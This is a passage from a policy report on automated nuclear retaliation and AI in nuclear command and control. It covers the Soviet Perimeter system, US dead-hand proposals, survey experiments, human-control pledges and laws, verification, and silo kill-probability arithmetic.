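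A 1985 Soviet memorandum is the best evidence against the most persistent legend about Perimeter, that it would launch missiles with no human involved. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) quotes the memorandum, written by Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party department that oversaw the military industry. Belyakov complained that nobody had paid enough attention to a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system," which top commanders would activate in a crisis, "with a notification to the adversary."

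Perimeter had already been flight-tested by then. If it had been fully automatic, Belyakov would have had no reason to complain. Podvig concludes from the Soviet documents that the idea of automatic retaliation never won enough support among the leaders and that the command system never worked that way. Someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation and decide.

How much freedom the crew had is unknown. If their instructions left them no choice once the conditions were met, the system would have been close to automatic in practice, even with people at the controls. The Soviet documents also cannot show what Russia may have changed since. *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) cites an interview in which Viktor Yesin, a former commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, described the system as improved and functioning.

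### Whether Perimeter makes waiting safer

Some of the people who knew Perimeter best saw it as protection against a Soviet mistake. Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet officer who had worked on nuclear command systems, told the journalist Nicholas Thompson that if radar picked up an ominous but unclear signal, Soviet leaders could turn Perimeter on and wait. If the signal came from a flock of geese, they could turn it off. "That is why we have the system," Yarynich says in Thompson (2009). "To avoid a tragic mistake." WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes another of Thompson's interviewees, Zheleznyakov, who said the point was to "cool down all these hotheads" who might otherwise want to launch too early.

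Perimeter relieves one of the pressures to launch on warning, the fear of decapitation. A general secretary who trusted the reserve crew could wait twenty minutes to find out whether the warning was real, which suited a country that had chosen to ride out an attack. But Perimeter does nothing to protect missiles in their silos, so any pressure to launch them before they are destroyed would remain.

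Turning the system on also brings launch authority closer to a few officers in a bunker at the most dangerous point in a crisis. RAND examines three routes to an accidental nuclear war: a false indication of attack from the Dead Hand, a false alarm from early-warning sensors, and the escalation of a conventional war near Russia.

Requiring both an explosion and a loss of contact is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because a single event could satisfy both conditions. If terrorists or a third country set off one nuclear bomb in Moscow, the sensors would register an explosion and the leadership would fall silent. Podvig notes that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate for a single detonation, which they could have taken for an accident. With the leaders dead, the crew would have to make that judgment with much less information.

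A system like Perimeter probably reduces the pressure to launch on warning, as long as it waits for explosions and leaves the last step to people. But the evidence for this is thin. Yarynich and Zheleznyakov explained what the system was for, but they did not describe a crisis in which a Soviet leader waited because of it.

### An American dead hand

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, specialists with long careers in the American nuclear forces, proposed that the United States consider a dead hand of its own. They argued that "attack-time compression" was making the existing command system too slow. They pointed to stealthy cruise missiles and quoted a RAND engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile might leave only six minutes.

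Lowther and McGiffin considered four ways to deal with the short time the United States would have to respond to an attack. It could build forces that would survive a surprise attack, for example by putting its ICBMs on trucks and trains. It could attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was preparing to strike. It could place missiles near its enemies' borders, so that they would face the same short deadlines and agree to negotiate. The fourth option was a command system based on artificial intelligence. The president would decide in advance how to answer each kind of attack, and the system would detect an attack, select the approved response and order it.

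This system would differ from Perimeter in its use of AI and, more importantly, in when it could launch. Perimeter launches only after nuclear explosions have occurred and the leaders have fallen silent, which gives leaders a reason to wait. In the American version, Lowther and McGiffin wrote, "the system itself would determine the response based on its own assessment" of the incoming threat. It would therefore automate launch on warning, since it could fire before anything had exploded and while the president was still alive.

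*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) proposes a system that would give the president more control. Soon after an election, the new president would work through a range of attack scenarios with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and show the president which of those responses best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to a scenario and authorize the chosen response itself. The president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the enemy about the switch.

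Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree before the system passed on an assessment, and a human would step in if they disagreed. Lowther and McGiffin oppose using a general AI and say that their design does not give artificial intelligence the authority to decide. Although the president would choose the response to each scenario, in automatic mode software would still decide whether one of those scenarios was happening, and that is the judgment most exposed to a false alarm. Agreement among algorithms also offers less protection if they all draw on the same faulty sensor.

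The proposal's one clear merit is that a president would choose a response in peacetime, with hours to think, which should produce better decisions than choosing in seven minutes. Presidents do not normally take part in nuclear exercises, so a real attack could otherwise be the first time a president seriously considered the options. But a president could get the same benefit by preparing this way without ever switching the system to automatic.

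#### The replies

A few weeks after the first article, O'Brien (2019) replied in *Whither Skynet?* that the threat was overstated. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary warhead, but it is slower over long distances, so it gives leaders more time. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo can threaten ports but not Strategic Command, which is inland in Nebraska. Submarine-launched cruise missiles are a real danger to Washington, but they already were during the Cold War.

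O'Brien's other objection is that the system might receive false or incomplete data. An enemy has every reason to feed false data to American sensors before a war, and may destroy them once fighting begins. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a computer's success at the board game Go, but O'Brien points out that Go players always know where every piece is. He also suggests that if designers made the system tolerant enough to ignore missing or strange data, it might recognize a real attack no faster than the people it replaced.

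Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, raised the problem of training data in Field's article. No country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another nuclear power, so an algorithm would have to learn from simulations. Lowther and McGiffin replied in 2024 that existing sensors collect plenty of data for narrow tasks, such as recognizing the heat of an ICBM launch. Both points hold because they concern different tasks. Software can learn to recognize a missile launch from test flights, but there is no data from a real nuclear missile attack to show it how one differs from a convincing false alarm.

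Horowitz also doubted that the United States needed the system, because its submarines could retaliate no matter how fast an attack arrived. Lowther and McGiffin answer that relying on a second strike means accepting a first one, which would kill many Americans and perhaps the president. But an automatic launch could prevent those deaths only by deterring the attack, and submarines at sea already provide a strong deterrent if someone can command them.

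There are cheaper ways to make sure someone can order retaliation. O'Brien suggests more mobile command posts, an Air Force One that can refuel in flight, and letters of last resort. In Britain, each prime minister leaves these sealed instructions aboard the missile submarines for the captains to open if the government has been destroyed.

### Officers or machines

Letters of last resort and pre-delegation solve the same problem as an automatic system, but they rely on a person. The three arrangements differ mainly in what evidence they require and whether anyone can still refuse to fire.

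| Arrangement | Conditions for a launch | Who or what decides | Can anyone still decline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British letters of last resort | The government is gone | A submarine captain, guided by the letter | Yes |
| American pre-delegation, from Eisenhower to Reagan | Confirmed nuclear strikes and no contact with leaders | Senior commanders | Yes |
| Perimeter | Preliminary command, nuclear explosions, and loss of the leadership and General Staff | Officers at the reserve command post | Probably |
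| Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode | Sensors report incoming weapons | Software, using the president's earlier choices | Only if the algorithms disagree or the president switches it off in time |
| Kahn's doomsday machine | A set number of nuclear explosions | A computer | No |

An officer can notice that a reported attack is implausible because it is far too small or comes from an unlikely country. But an officer who is free to use judgment can also launch without good reason, or refuse to launch when the leaders would have wanted retaliation. A machine that worked as its designers intended would do neither.

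Ryabikhin writes that the designers of Russia's early-warning satellites first planned to have an operator check the images, then removed that step. They reasoned that highly qualified experts had written and tested the algorithm, whereas an operator had less training and might be affected by emotion. The operator can still argue that a warning is mistaken, but the system raises the threat level by itself.

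Deterrence depends as much on what an enemy believes as on the machinery. An attacker might hope that a surviving officer would see no point in killing millions of people once the war was lost. Automatic retaliation removes that hope, but it also removes the chance that someone will recognize a false alarm. Pre-delegation is therefore better for a country that worries mainly about a mistaken launch. Automation appeals most to leaders who do not trust their officers.

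### North Korea's law

North Korea's nuclear policy law of September 2022 gives Kim Jong Un sole authority over nuclear weapons. Under the law, if an attack puts the command system in danger, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately," following an "operation plan decided in advance," according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*.

The conditions in North Korea's nuclear law are much looser than Perimeter's. The clause requires only that the command system be "placed in danger owing to an attack by hostile forces," according to the state news agency, as quoted in Lincoln Daily News' *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N.Korea nuclear law*. The attack need not be nuclear, and Kim need not be dead or out of contact, so a conventional strike on a command bunker could be enough.

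That wording does not mention a computer, so "automatically" may simply mean that commanders have standing orders to fire, which would be a form of pre-delegation. Lincoln Daily News' *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive* reports analysts' concern that the risk of a catastrophic miscalculation would rise if Kim passed launch authority to lower commanders in a crisis.

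North Korea's motive is easier to identify. South Korea's military strategy includes a plan called Kill Chain for striking the North before it can attack, and American and South Korean forces have practiced strikes on its leadership. North Korea uses the law to tell them that killing Kim would not prevent a nuclear response. It has since amended its constitution, in March 2026, and published the text in November. Cole (2026) reports in *North Korea drops new constitution* that the changes further strengthen Kim's authority over the nuclear forces. As the arsenal comes to depend more on Kim, an enemy might gain more by killing him, and it becomes more useful to him if others believe that retaliation would be automatic.

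### Testing automated threats on voters and MPs

An automatic system might also help a country that wants to threaten others. A threat to use nuclear weapons over a small piece of territory is hard to believe when the target can retaliate, because carrying it out would be suicidal. A computer would carry it out anyway. A leader who hands over the decision is like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window, so that only the other driver can swerve.

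*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. Respondents read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against the invading troops. In one version Putin keeps control of the decision, and in the other Russia's AI systems will launch automatically if they detect a NATO attack. Both versions say that British and American intelligence has confirmed the order.

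In September 2023, 800 members of the public each read about either an automated or a human-controlled Russian threat to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed a line. Those who read about the automated threat thought Russia was more likely to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, by 12.3 percentage points. Twenty percent of them strongly opposed crossing it, compared with 10.9 percent of those who read about the human-controlled threat. The group that read about the automated threat also thought an accidental launch was more likely, by 13 points.

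A second experiment, in February 2024, had about 1,060 participants and omitted the statement that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The automated threat was again more believable, but its effect on people's willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), an August summary of the research, reports that automation raised the threat's credibility among the public by over 13 points. That figure presumably comes from this larger sample, since the summary mentions more than 1,000 citizens.

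The third experiment, in October 2024, involved 117 members of Parliament, who each read both versions in random order. They were about nine points less likely to support crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated, a difference of ten or eleven MPs. Yet they did not find the automated threat more believable. On average, they put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike at 38.5 percent when Putin would decide and 39.1 percent when a computer would. Their estimates of the risk of an accident also did not differ significantly between the two versions.

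The MPs' answers fit poorly with the theory that automation works by making a threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, since nobody can bargain with it, and so backed down to avoid the worst outcome. Or MPs may have thought that giving in to something so unprecedented would be easier to explain to voters. The experiment did not test either explanation.

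It also provides little evidence about retaliation after a nuclear attack, which is what the Soviet Union built Perimeter for. The fictional Putin uses automation to protect a conquest, and the computer fires in response to a conventional attack. A threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack is already much easier to believe, so automation may add less to its credibility. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such systems, and they warn that the small advantage they found might tempt a government losing a war.

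### Secrecy, proof and error

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union switches on a doomsday machine a few days before it plans to announce it, and the world ends because the machine is still secret. The real Soviet government did not announce Perimeter either. Podvig finds that it never tried to explain to the United States how its command system guarded against decapitation. A secret system could still reassure Soviet leaders that they did not have to launch immediately, but it could not deter an American attack on them. Belyakov saw this problem, so the proposal in his memorandum included telling the enemy about the system.

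If a government announces such a system, the enemy may not believe it. No government would prove the claim by handing over the source code, since an enemy could search it for weaknesses. Leaders also dislike giving up control, and if claiming automation brings an advantage, they have a reason to lie. A test flight could show that command rockets work, but not that they would launch without human approval. Schwartz and Horowitz reply in their August article that even a reasonable chance that the system is real may make an enemy cautious. Their respondents did not have to judge that chance, because in the scenario intelligence agencies had already confirmed the system.

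The hardest problem is the one Kahn identified. Schwartz and Horowitz recall the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped to wipe out hundreds of billions of dollars of market value within minutes. Share prices recovered, but an ICBM cannot be recalled after launch. An automated system would also be an obvious target for a hacker who wanted two enemies to destroy each other. Machine learning could make errors harder to foresee than they are in a system with fixed rules, because even the designers may not understand how the system reaches a conclusion.

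How serious this danger is depends on what triggers the system. In September 1983 Soviet satellites reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. A system that fired on sensor warnings might have started a war that night. Perimeter would not have fired, even if leaders had switched it on, because nothing had exploded and communications with Moscow still worked. Waiting for explosions prevents that kind of mistake but gives up the speed that Lowther and McGiffin wanted from automation.

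## The case for AI that advises while humans decide

A government can use AI to sort sensor data, check warnings, prepare plans and keep communications working while people decide whether to launch. The United States, China, Britain and France have all promised some form of human control over nuclear weapons, and many military officers want AI in a supporting role. This arrangement offers some of the speed that Lowther and McGiffin wanted and still lets an officer like Petrov judge an alarm false. Critics reply that a president with seven minutes to decide may have no practical choice but to follow the software's advice.

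### Why officers want an AI adviser

*On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, lists the five functions of NC3 in the 2022 US policy review: detecting and characterizing an attack, adapting plans, connecting the president with advisers, delivering and carrying out orders, and managing the forces. The decision to fire is a small part of this. Much of the rest is handling data and messages, so an AI system could do a great deal of work while being kept well away from the launch decision.

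Hays also describes the "always/never" rule for American nuclear weapons, which must always work when the president orders their use and never be usable without that order. AI could help with the first requirement by predicting failures in a radio network, so that an order is more likely to get through. It could also recognize solar glare or a harmless space launch, making a president less likely to give an order by mistake. Giving AI the authority to fire might make retaliation more certain, but only by taking control away from the president.

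Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general who once headed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, supports an advisory role for AI, with many reservations. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, he expects AI to be valuable and low-risk for designing warheads and keeping them safe. He accepts that it could also improve early warning and help monitor arms control agreements. But he thinks that greatly speeding up launch decisions, or removing people from them, would probably do more harm than good.

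Shanahan would leave the decision to people because he believes machines cannot replicate common sense, causal reasoning or moral judgment. But machines may eventually replicate some of these, and he expects AI to match or exceed human performance in more and more national security work. A better reason is that nobody can recall a missile after launch, and if AI only advises, someone still has a chance to catch its mistakes before then.

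Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation is more enthusiastic. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), he proposes that the Pentagon use AI to predict how an enemy would react. He imagines a war in which American planners consider destroying a Chinese naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. A model of Chinese decision-making might estimate a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 percent chance of no response, a 10 percent chance of a nuclear strike on the base in Guam, and a 2 percent chance of one on Hawaii.

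Peters would also let a commander ask the model which nuclear response to a Chinese nuclear strike would most likely end the war. The answer would be one input among several, and people would choose the action and the targets. He argues that if AI can predict such reactions better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it.

Nobody knows how to test whether a model can estimate the risk of a nuclear response accurately. The figures in Peters's example add up to a 12 percent chance of one, and a planner would want to know whether the true figure was closer to 5 or to 25. Researchers would need several hundred comparable crises even to distinguish a 2 percent risk from a 4 percent risk. Human experts lack this evidence too, so its absence doesn't favor their estimates over the model's. Both are guesses, but the model's is harder to treat as one because it comes as an exact percentage.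 Peters's planners would have hours or days to question a forecast, but after a missile warning they would have only minutes.

### Official plans and outside inference

General Anthony Cotton, the head of Strategic Command, gave the clearest official account of American plans in testimony to the Senate in March 2025. He said the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making," and he saw opportunities to bring it into "the nuclear systems architecture." He said AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans," and promised a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. In the passage Hays quotes, he did not say which systems would get AI or when.

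Six months later, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. Cotton's remark about the nuclear architecture suggests otherwise, although he described an ambition and named no program. Shanahan considers indirect use all but certain. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and the people who run them also receive information from many ordinary sensors and intelligence networks.

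*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, draws on official documents and on technical, media and industry reports. In the United States, Saalman finds signs of AI mainly in support work, such as diagnosing faults in NC3 equipment, planning maintenance for B-52 bombers and managing the warhead stockpile. The national laboratories, which design and maintain the warheads, use OpenAI's models. Saalman says only that AI may have been integrated in some of these areas, and none of them involves a launch decision.

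China has published much less about its nuclear command system, and most of what outsiders know comes from secondary sources. Saalman lists radars, early-warning platforms and two types of bomber among the Chinese equipment thought to use AI for situational awareness or decision-making. She expects AI to help the Rocket Force sort large amounts of data quickly. Some Chinese academics favor such uses. In 2018, researchers at Tsinghua University argued that better reconnaissance would give leaders more credible information about rivals they did not trust. In 2022, an academic at Dalian Maritime University suggested that AI could make early warning more reliable and so reduce misjudgment. Other Chinese experts fear that AI will speed up escalation and weaken deterrence. None of these writings are official statements of government plans.

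The public evidence is thinnest for Russia. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to put AI into conventional and nuclear command systems, but he gives no Russian example. Apart from the unconfirmed claim about AI in Perimeter, most of the evidence concerns older automation, such as that in Russia's early-warning satellite system.

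### When advice becomes the decision

Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, calls the "human in the loop" principle necessary but insufficient. He fears that commanders under pressure will receive menus of responses from an algorithm and overlook more creative solutions. He also warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

Weiner's survey experiment suggested that the options presented to a decision-maker can influence the decision even if that person has full authority. Software that prepared and ranked the president's strike options could therefore influence the president's choice without having permission to fire.

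Suppose an AI system rated an attack as 97 percent certain and recommended a response. The president would have no time to examine the rating, and perhaps nobody on the call could explain it. The president would need a reason to reject the advice but not to accept it. Supporters can fairly answer that a president today depends just as heavily on a one-minute briefing from a colonel. But the president can ask the colonel about any doubts, and one colonel's error does not appear in every command center at once, as an error in a shared AI system could.

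Leaders may not know they are taking advice from AI. Shanahan worries that an analyst far from the nuclear forces might use a language model to summarize intelligence, and that the summary might shape a nuclear assessment without anyone saying where it came from. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. In September 2025 he judged language models too brittle, skewed and opaque for such work. Models have improved greatly since then, which weakens his objection about brittleness more than the one about opacity.

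Some critics would therefore limit what AI may do, as well as require humans to make the final decision. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill on June 2, 2026, that would ban AI from nuclear weapons targeting, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Kimball proposes that nuclear-armed states hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks," which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. For example, a firebreak might prevent an AI system that selects conventional targets from assigning a missile to an enemy's nuclear command bunker.

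The strictest approach would keep machine learning out of warning and decision support, leaving both to people and to software with fixed rules. This would make errors easier to trace, but it would give up any improvement AI might bring in recognizing false alarms. It would also be hard to enforce, because AI could still influence the intelligence reports that nuclear staff read. Firebreaks have a similar weakness, because a mistaken assessment could still persuade a president even if AI is prevented from acting.

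Kimball also wants states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. This is the most direct way to address the problem of acting on advice under a deadline, because a president with a day to decide can ask other people to check the software's output.

### Laws, pledges and votes

Governments have written several rules on AI and nuclear weapons since 2022. The rules cover different parts of the process, and few are binding.

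| Rule or pledge | What it covers | Legal force | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| British, French and American paper, 2022 | Actions that inform or carry out a nuclear decision | Political pledge | Does not mention AI |
| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political pledge | No agreed definition of human control |
| Section 1638 of the US defense act for fiscal 2025 | Nuclear safeguards, including human action to carry out an order | US statement of policy | Law since December 2024 |
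| UN Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | All nuclear command, control and communications | Not binding | Six nuclear-armed states voted against |
| US national security AI memorandum, June 2026 | AI throughout US national security agencies | Binds agencies until a president changes it | Public text does not mention nuclear weapons |
| Senate committee's draft defense bill for fiscal 2027 | The decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | Would bind the Pentagon if enacted | Not yet law |

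Section 1638 was the first US law on the subject. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a statement by an advocacy group that lobbied for the provision, explains that the law allows AI in early warning and strategic communications but leaves decisions on nuclear use to people. Congress worded it mildly, saying that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards," including the checks on messages from command authorities and the need for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision. This would be a reason to object to a system that launched missiles by itself, but it does not limit how much of the president's information may come from AI.

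Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima on November 16, 2024, to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." This was the first time the two countries had made this promise together, but it also does not cover the use of AI for warning or advice. In its arms control white paper a year later, China returned to an older phrase, human control over "relevant weapon systems," which does not name nuclear weapons. Saalman takes this as a sign that China's position could change. But a paper about military AI in general might use general language anyway, so the change in wording is weak evidence of a change in policy.

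Britain, France and the United States made the broader promise in 2022, when they told other governments that they would maintain human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the pledge to warning and advice. The US State Department put a similar sentence in its first draft of a declaration on military AI, then dropped it. As Shanahan points out, the published declaration does not mention nuclear weapons.

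In December 2025, the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI in Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrines stating that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. Russia is not among the countries whose pledges the Assembly noted. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations record lists Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine that voted against, while China abstained.

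Britain, France and the United States opposed Resolution 80/23 although they had already endorsed its principle. The resolution asked for more than they had promised, including published doctrines and reports to international meetings. The Trump administration also objects to international control of AI in general. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the American delegation said that another resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime" for the technology. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, still values Resolution 80/23 as a basis for further talks, and the Assembly put the subject on its agenda for the following year.

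The American rules became less clear in June 2026. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered national security agencies to adopt AI faster and rescinded a 2024 Biden memorandum and its associated guidance. That guidance had forbidden agencies to use AI to remove a human from the loop in actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. The public text of the new memorandum requires AI to be reliable and controllable and requires the Pentagon to respect the chain of command, but it contains no nuclear rule. A classified annex, which was due within 90 days, may contain one.

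Trump also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to revise Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The 2023 version requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that has never had a clear definition. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the memorandum and an executive order from the same week as a turn toward caution. The public text gives little support for that view on nuclear weapons, where it replaced an explicit prohibition with general principles.

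Congress could restore the prohibition by law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would bar AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon." Senator Edward Markey and three members of the House had sought such a ban in 2023. The committee largely followed a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and its Republican majority accepted the text. The committee also borrowed from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam but left out Gillibrand's ban on AI in nuclear targeting. Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin introduced separate bills on military AI.

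The House and Senate then had to agree on a single text. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is dated December 8, and The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026) describes it as the compromise version. The committee's ban will bind the Pentagon only if Congress passes and the president signs a bill that includes it. Even then, AI could rate a warning or recommend a strike.

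### What human control would require

In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams questions what human control means if leaders rely on AI assessments or need AI to keep up with fast-moving events. A person can press the final button and still have little control. More control would require time, independent information, the authority to refuse and evidence from tests.

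The time a president has to decide depends more on the launch plan than on the software. If a submarine attack from close to the coast left no time for judgment, the president's approval would be a formality. A government could set a minimum time for the president to deliberate and accept that it might lose some of its silo missiles in the meantime.

Independent information matters because AI could undo the benefit of having two kinds of sensor. In the earlier example, the chance that satellites and radars would both report a false attack in a given half hour was one in 100 million. Suppose a single AI model now interprets both sets of data and has a one in a million chance of misreading both in the same way. The chance that both sensors seem to confirm a false attack rises to slightly more than one in a million, about 100 times as high as before, even though the sensors are no worse. Officers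 would therefore need to see each sensor's data without the model's interpretation and have enough practice to read it.

People at several levels need the authority to refuse. The warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command should be able to report no confidence in an attack that the software rates as certain. This is hard because an officer who wrongly overrules the machine might be blamed for the loss of 400 missiles, while one who wrongly accepts its assessment can blame the system. Written rules could protect officers who doubt the software and specify that nothing is launched if time runs out before a person decides.

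Tests would show whether people use this authority. During exercises, instructors could make the AI give wrong advice without telling the crew, then count how often someone noticed. Crews that see only correct advice in training have little reason to keep checking it. The Senate committee's draft would require tests of autonomous and AI systems against adversaries who adapt, and a central record of failures and near misses. But the Pentagon office that would oversee the testing faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. Shanahan says no existing simulation can reproduce the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, so good test results would still leave some doubt.

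### Checking a promise about software

Under arms control treaties, inspectors could count missiles and compare the total with a limit, but they could not check a promise of human control this way. Even if a government let a rival inspect its nuclear command software, the inspectors would have to establish that the copy they saw was the one in use. Technicians could also replace the software after the inspectors left, and satellite images would not reveal the change as they would a new silo.

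Even full access would not let inspectors verify that humans remain in control. They could not tell from the billions of numbers in a large machine-learning model how it would respond to an attack unlike any in its training data. Human control also depends on how people use the output. An advisory program becomes the decision-maker if an officer approves every warning automatically instead of examining it. In Lowther and McGiffin's design, a president could switch from manual to automatic mode during a crisis, long after any inspection.

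Williams proposes that each nuclear-armed state conduct fail-safe reviews of its own systems, which are comprehensive, independent and periodic studies of how to prevent the accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Reviewers with security clearances could trace where AI enters the process, including through intelligence and conventional systems, and identify which decisions depend on it. They could disconnect a model during an exercise to see whether officers could still assess a warning. They could also check whether an error in one system spreads to others.

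Williams warns that earlier reviews may have rested on assumptions that no longer hold, such as that a system behaves largely as its designers intended and that engineers can test it adequately. A review that includes AI would need repeating as models change, and it would need people who understand both nuclear operations and advanced AI. Williams notes that few specialists in one field understand the other.

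A fail-safe review can reduce a country's own risk of a mistaken launch whether or not its rivals do the same. It gives rivals much less assurance, because they learn only what the government chooses to publish. Kimball would add independent audits and regular official reports on AI in nuclear operations. Governments could exchange testing methods and general findings without revealing any code, but a state that wanted to deceive the others could leave out its most dangerous system. Rivals can learn more from the forces they can observe. If a country keeps enough warheads at sea to retaliate days after an attack and stops practicing launch on warning, its promise to leave the decision to people is easier to believe.

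## How much of each force would survive a first strike

If enough of a country's weapons would survive an attack, it doesn't need to launch them before the first warhead lands. Supporters and critics of early launch disagree partly because they expect different numbers of weapons to survive, and partly because they want the surviving weapons for different purposes.

There is no agreed number of surviving warheads that is enough to deter a first strike. Kaushal and Dolzikova report that American planners once defined unacceptable damage to the Soviet Union as 400 delivered warheads, that Harold Brown later cut the figure to 200, and that Russian definitions are roughly similar. Far fewer than 200 would deter most governments, so that figure gives a cautious measure of how many must survive.

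### One warhead against one silo

A warhead destroys a silo only if it explodes close enough. Since the 1970s analysts have estimated the chance of that with a standard formula, which Snyder (2024), in *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*, sets out. Slightly simplified, it has two parts:

P = 1 − 0.5^[(LR ÷ CEP)²]

LR = 4,540 × (Y ÷ H)^(1/3)

The last column below shows the values that Bunn and Tsipis used in *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (1983) for a Soviet warhead aimed at a Minuteman silo.

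| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Single-shot kill probability, the chance that one working warhead destroys the silo | 63 percent |
| LR | Lethal radius, the greatest distance in meters at which the explosion still destroys the silo | About 300 |
| CEP | Circular error probable, the radius in meters of the circle within which half the warheads land | 250 |
| Y | Explosive yield, in megatons | 0.55 |
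| H | Hardness, the blast pressure the silo can withstand, in pounds per square inch (psi) | 2,000 |

If the lethal radius equals the CEP, half the warheads land close enough and P is 50 percent. If it is twice the CEP, P rises to 94 percent. Accuracy matters much more than yield. Doubling the yield of the Soviet warhead would raise its chance of a kill from 63 to about 80 percent, while halving its CEP would raise it to 98 percent.

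A single pressure figure gives only an approximate measure of a silo's hardness. Snyder explains that violent ground movement usually wrecks the missile, and that blast pressure is a convenient stand-in for it. The pressure from a larger explosion also lasts longer, so a silo that survives 1,000 psi from a 500-kiloton warhead might fail at the same pressure from a one-megaton warhead.

The formula also assumes that the warhead arrives and explodes. In an instruction quoted in the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, US Strategic Command defines reliability as the chance that a warhead detonates at its target, leaving aside anything the enemy does to stop it. Multiplying reliability by P gives the chance that a warhead assigned to a silo will destroy it.

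### An illustrative attack on 400 silos

Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that an attacker fires at 400 silos, that each warhead has an 85 percent chance of working, and that a working warhead has a 90 percent chance of destroying its silo. Each warhead fired then has a 76.5 percent chance of destroying its silo, so an attack with one warhead per silo leaves about 94 missiles. If the attacker fires two at each silo, and the second has the same chance regardless of what happened to the first, about 22 silos survive, or 5.5 percent.

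That second step assumes that the two warheads fail independently, so that a failure of the first makes a failure of the second no more likely. The table shows what happens when failures are not independent.

| Warheads per silo | Relation between the two | Missiles left |
|---|---|---|
| One | | 94 |
| Two | Independent | 22 |
| Two | If the first explodes but misses, its debris halves the second one's chance | 35 |
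| Two | Both use the same wrong target data, so if one working warhead misses, so does the other | 48 |
| Two | Both ride on the same missile, so either both work or neither does | 63 |
| Two | The second fails wherever the first fails | 94 |

Planners can take the two warheads from different missiles, so that one missile's failure doesn't stop both. They have less control over errors in target data or debris from the first explosion.

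Whether 22 or 94 Minuteman missiles survive makes little difference to American retaliation. Each missile carries one warhead, so the difference is 72 warheads, fewer than an average US submarine carries. The eight to ten submarines at sea carry between 720 and 900 warheads, more than three times the 200-warhead standard.

A president who hoped to destroy the attacker's remaining weapons might still regard 22 survivors as a disaster.

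### What the arithmetic leaves out

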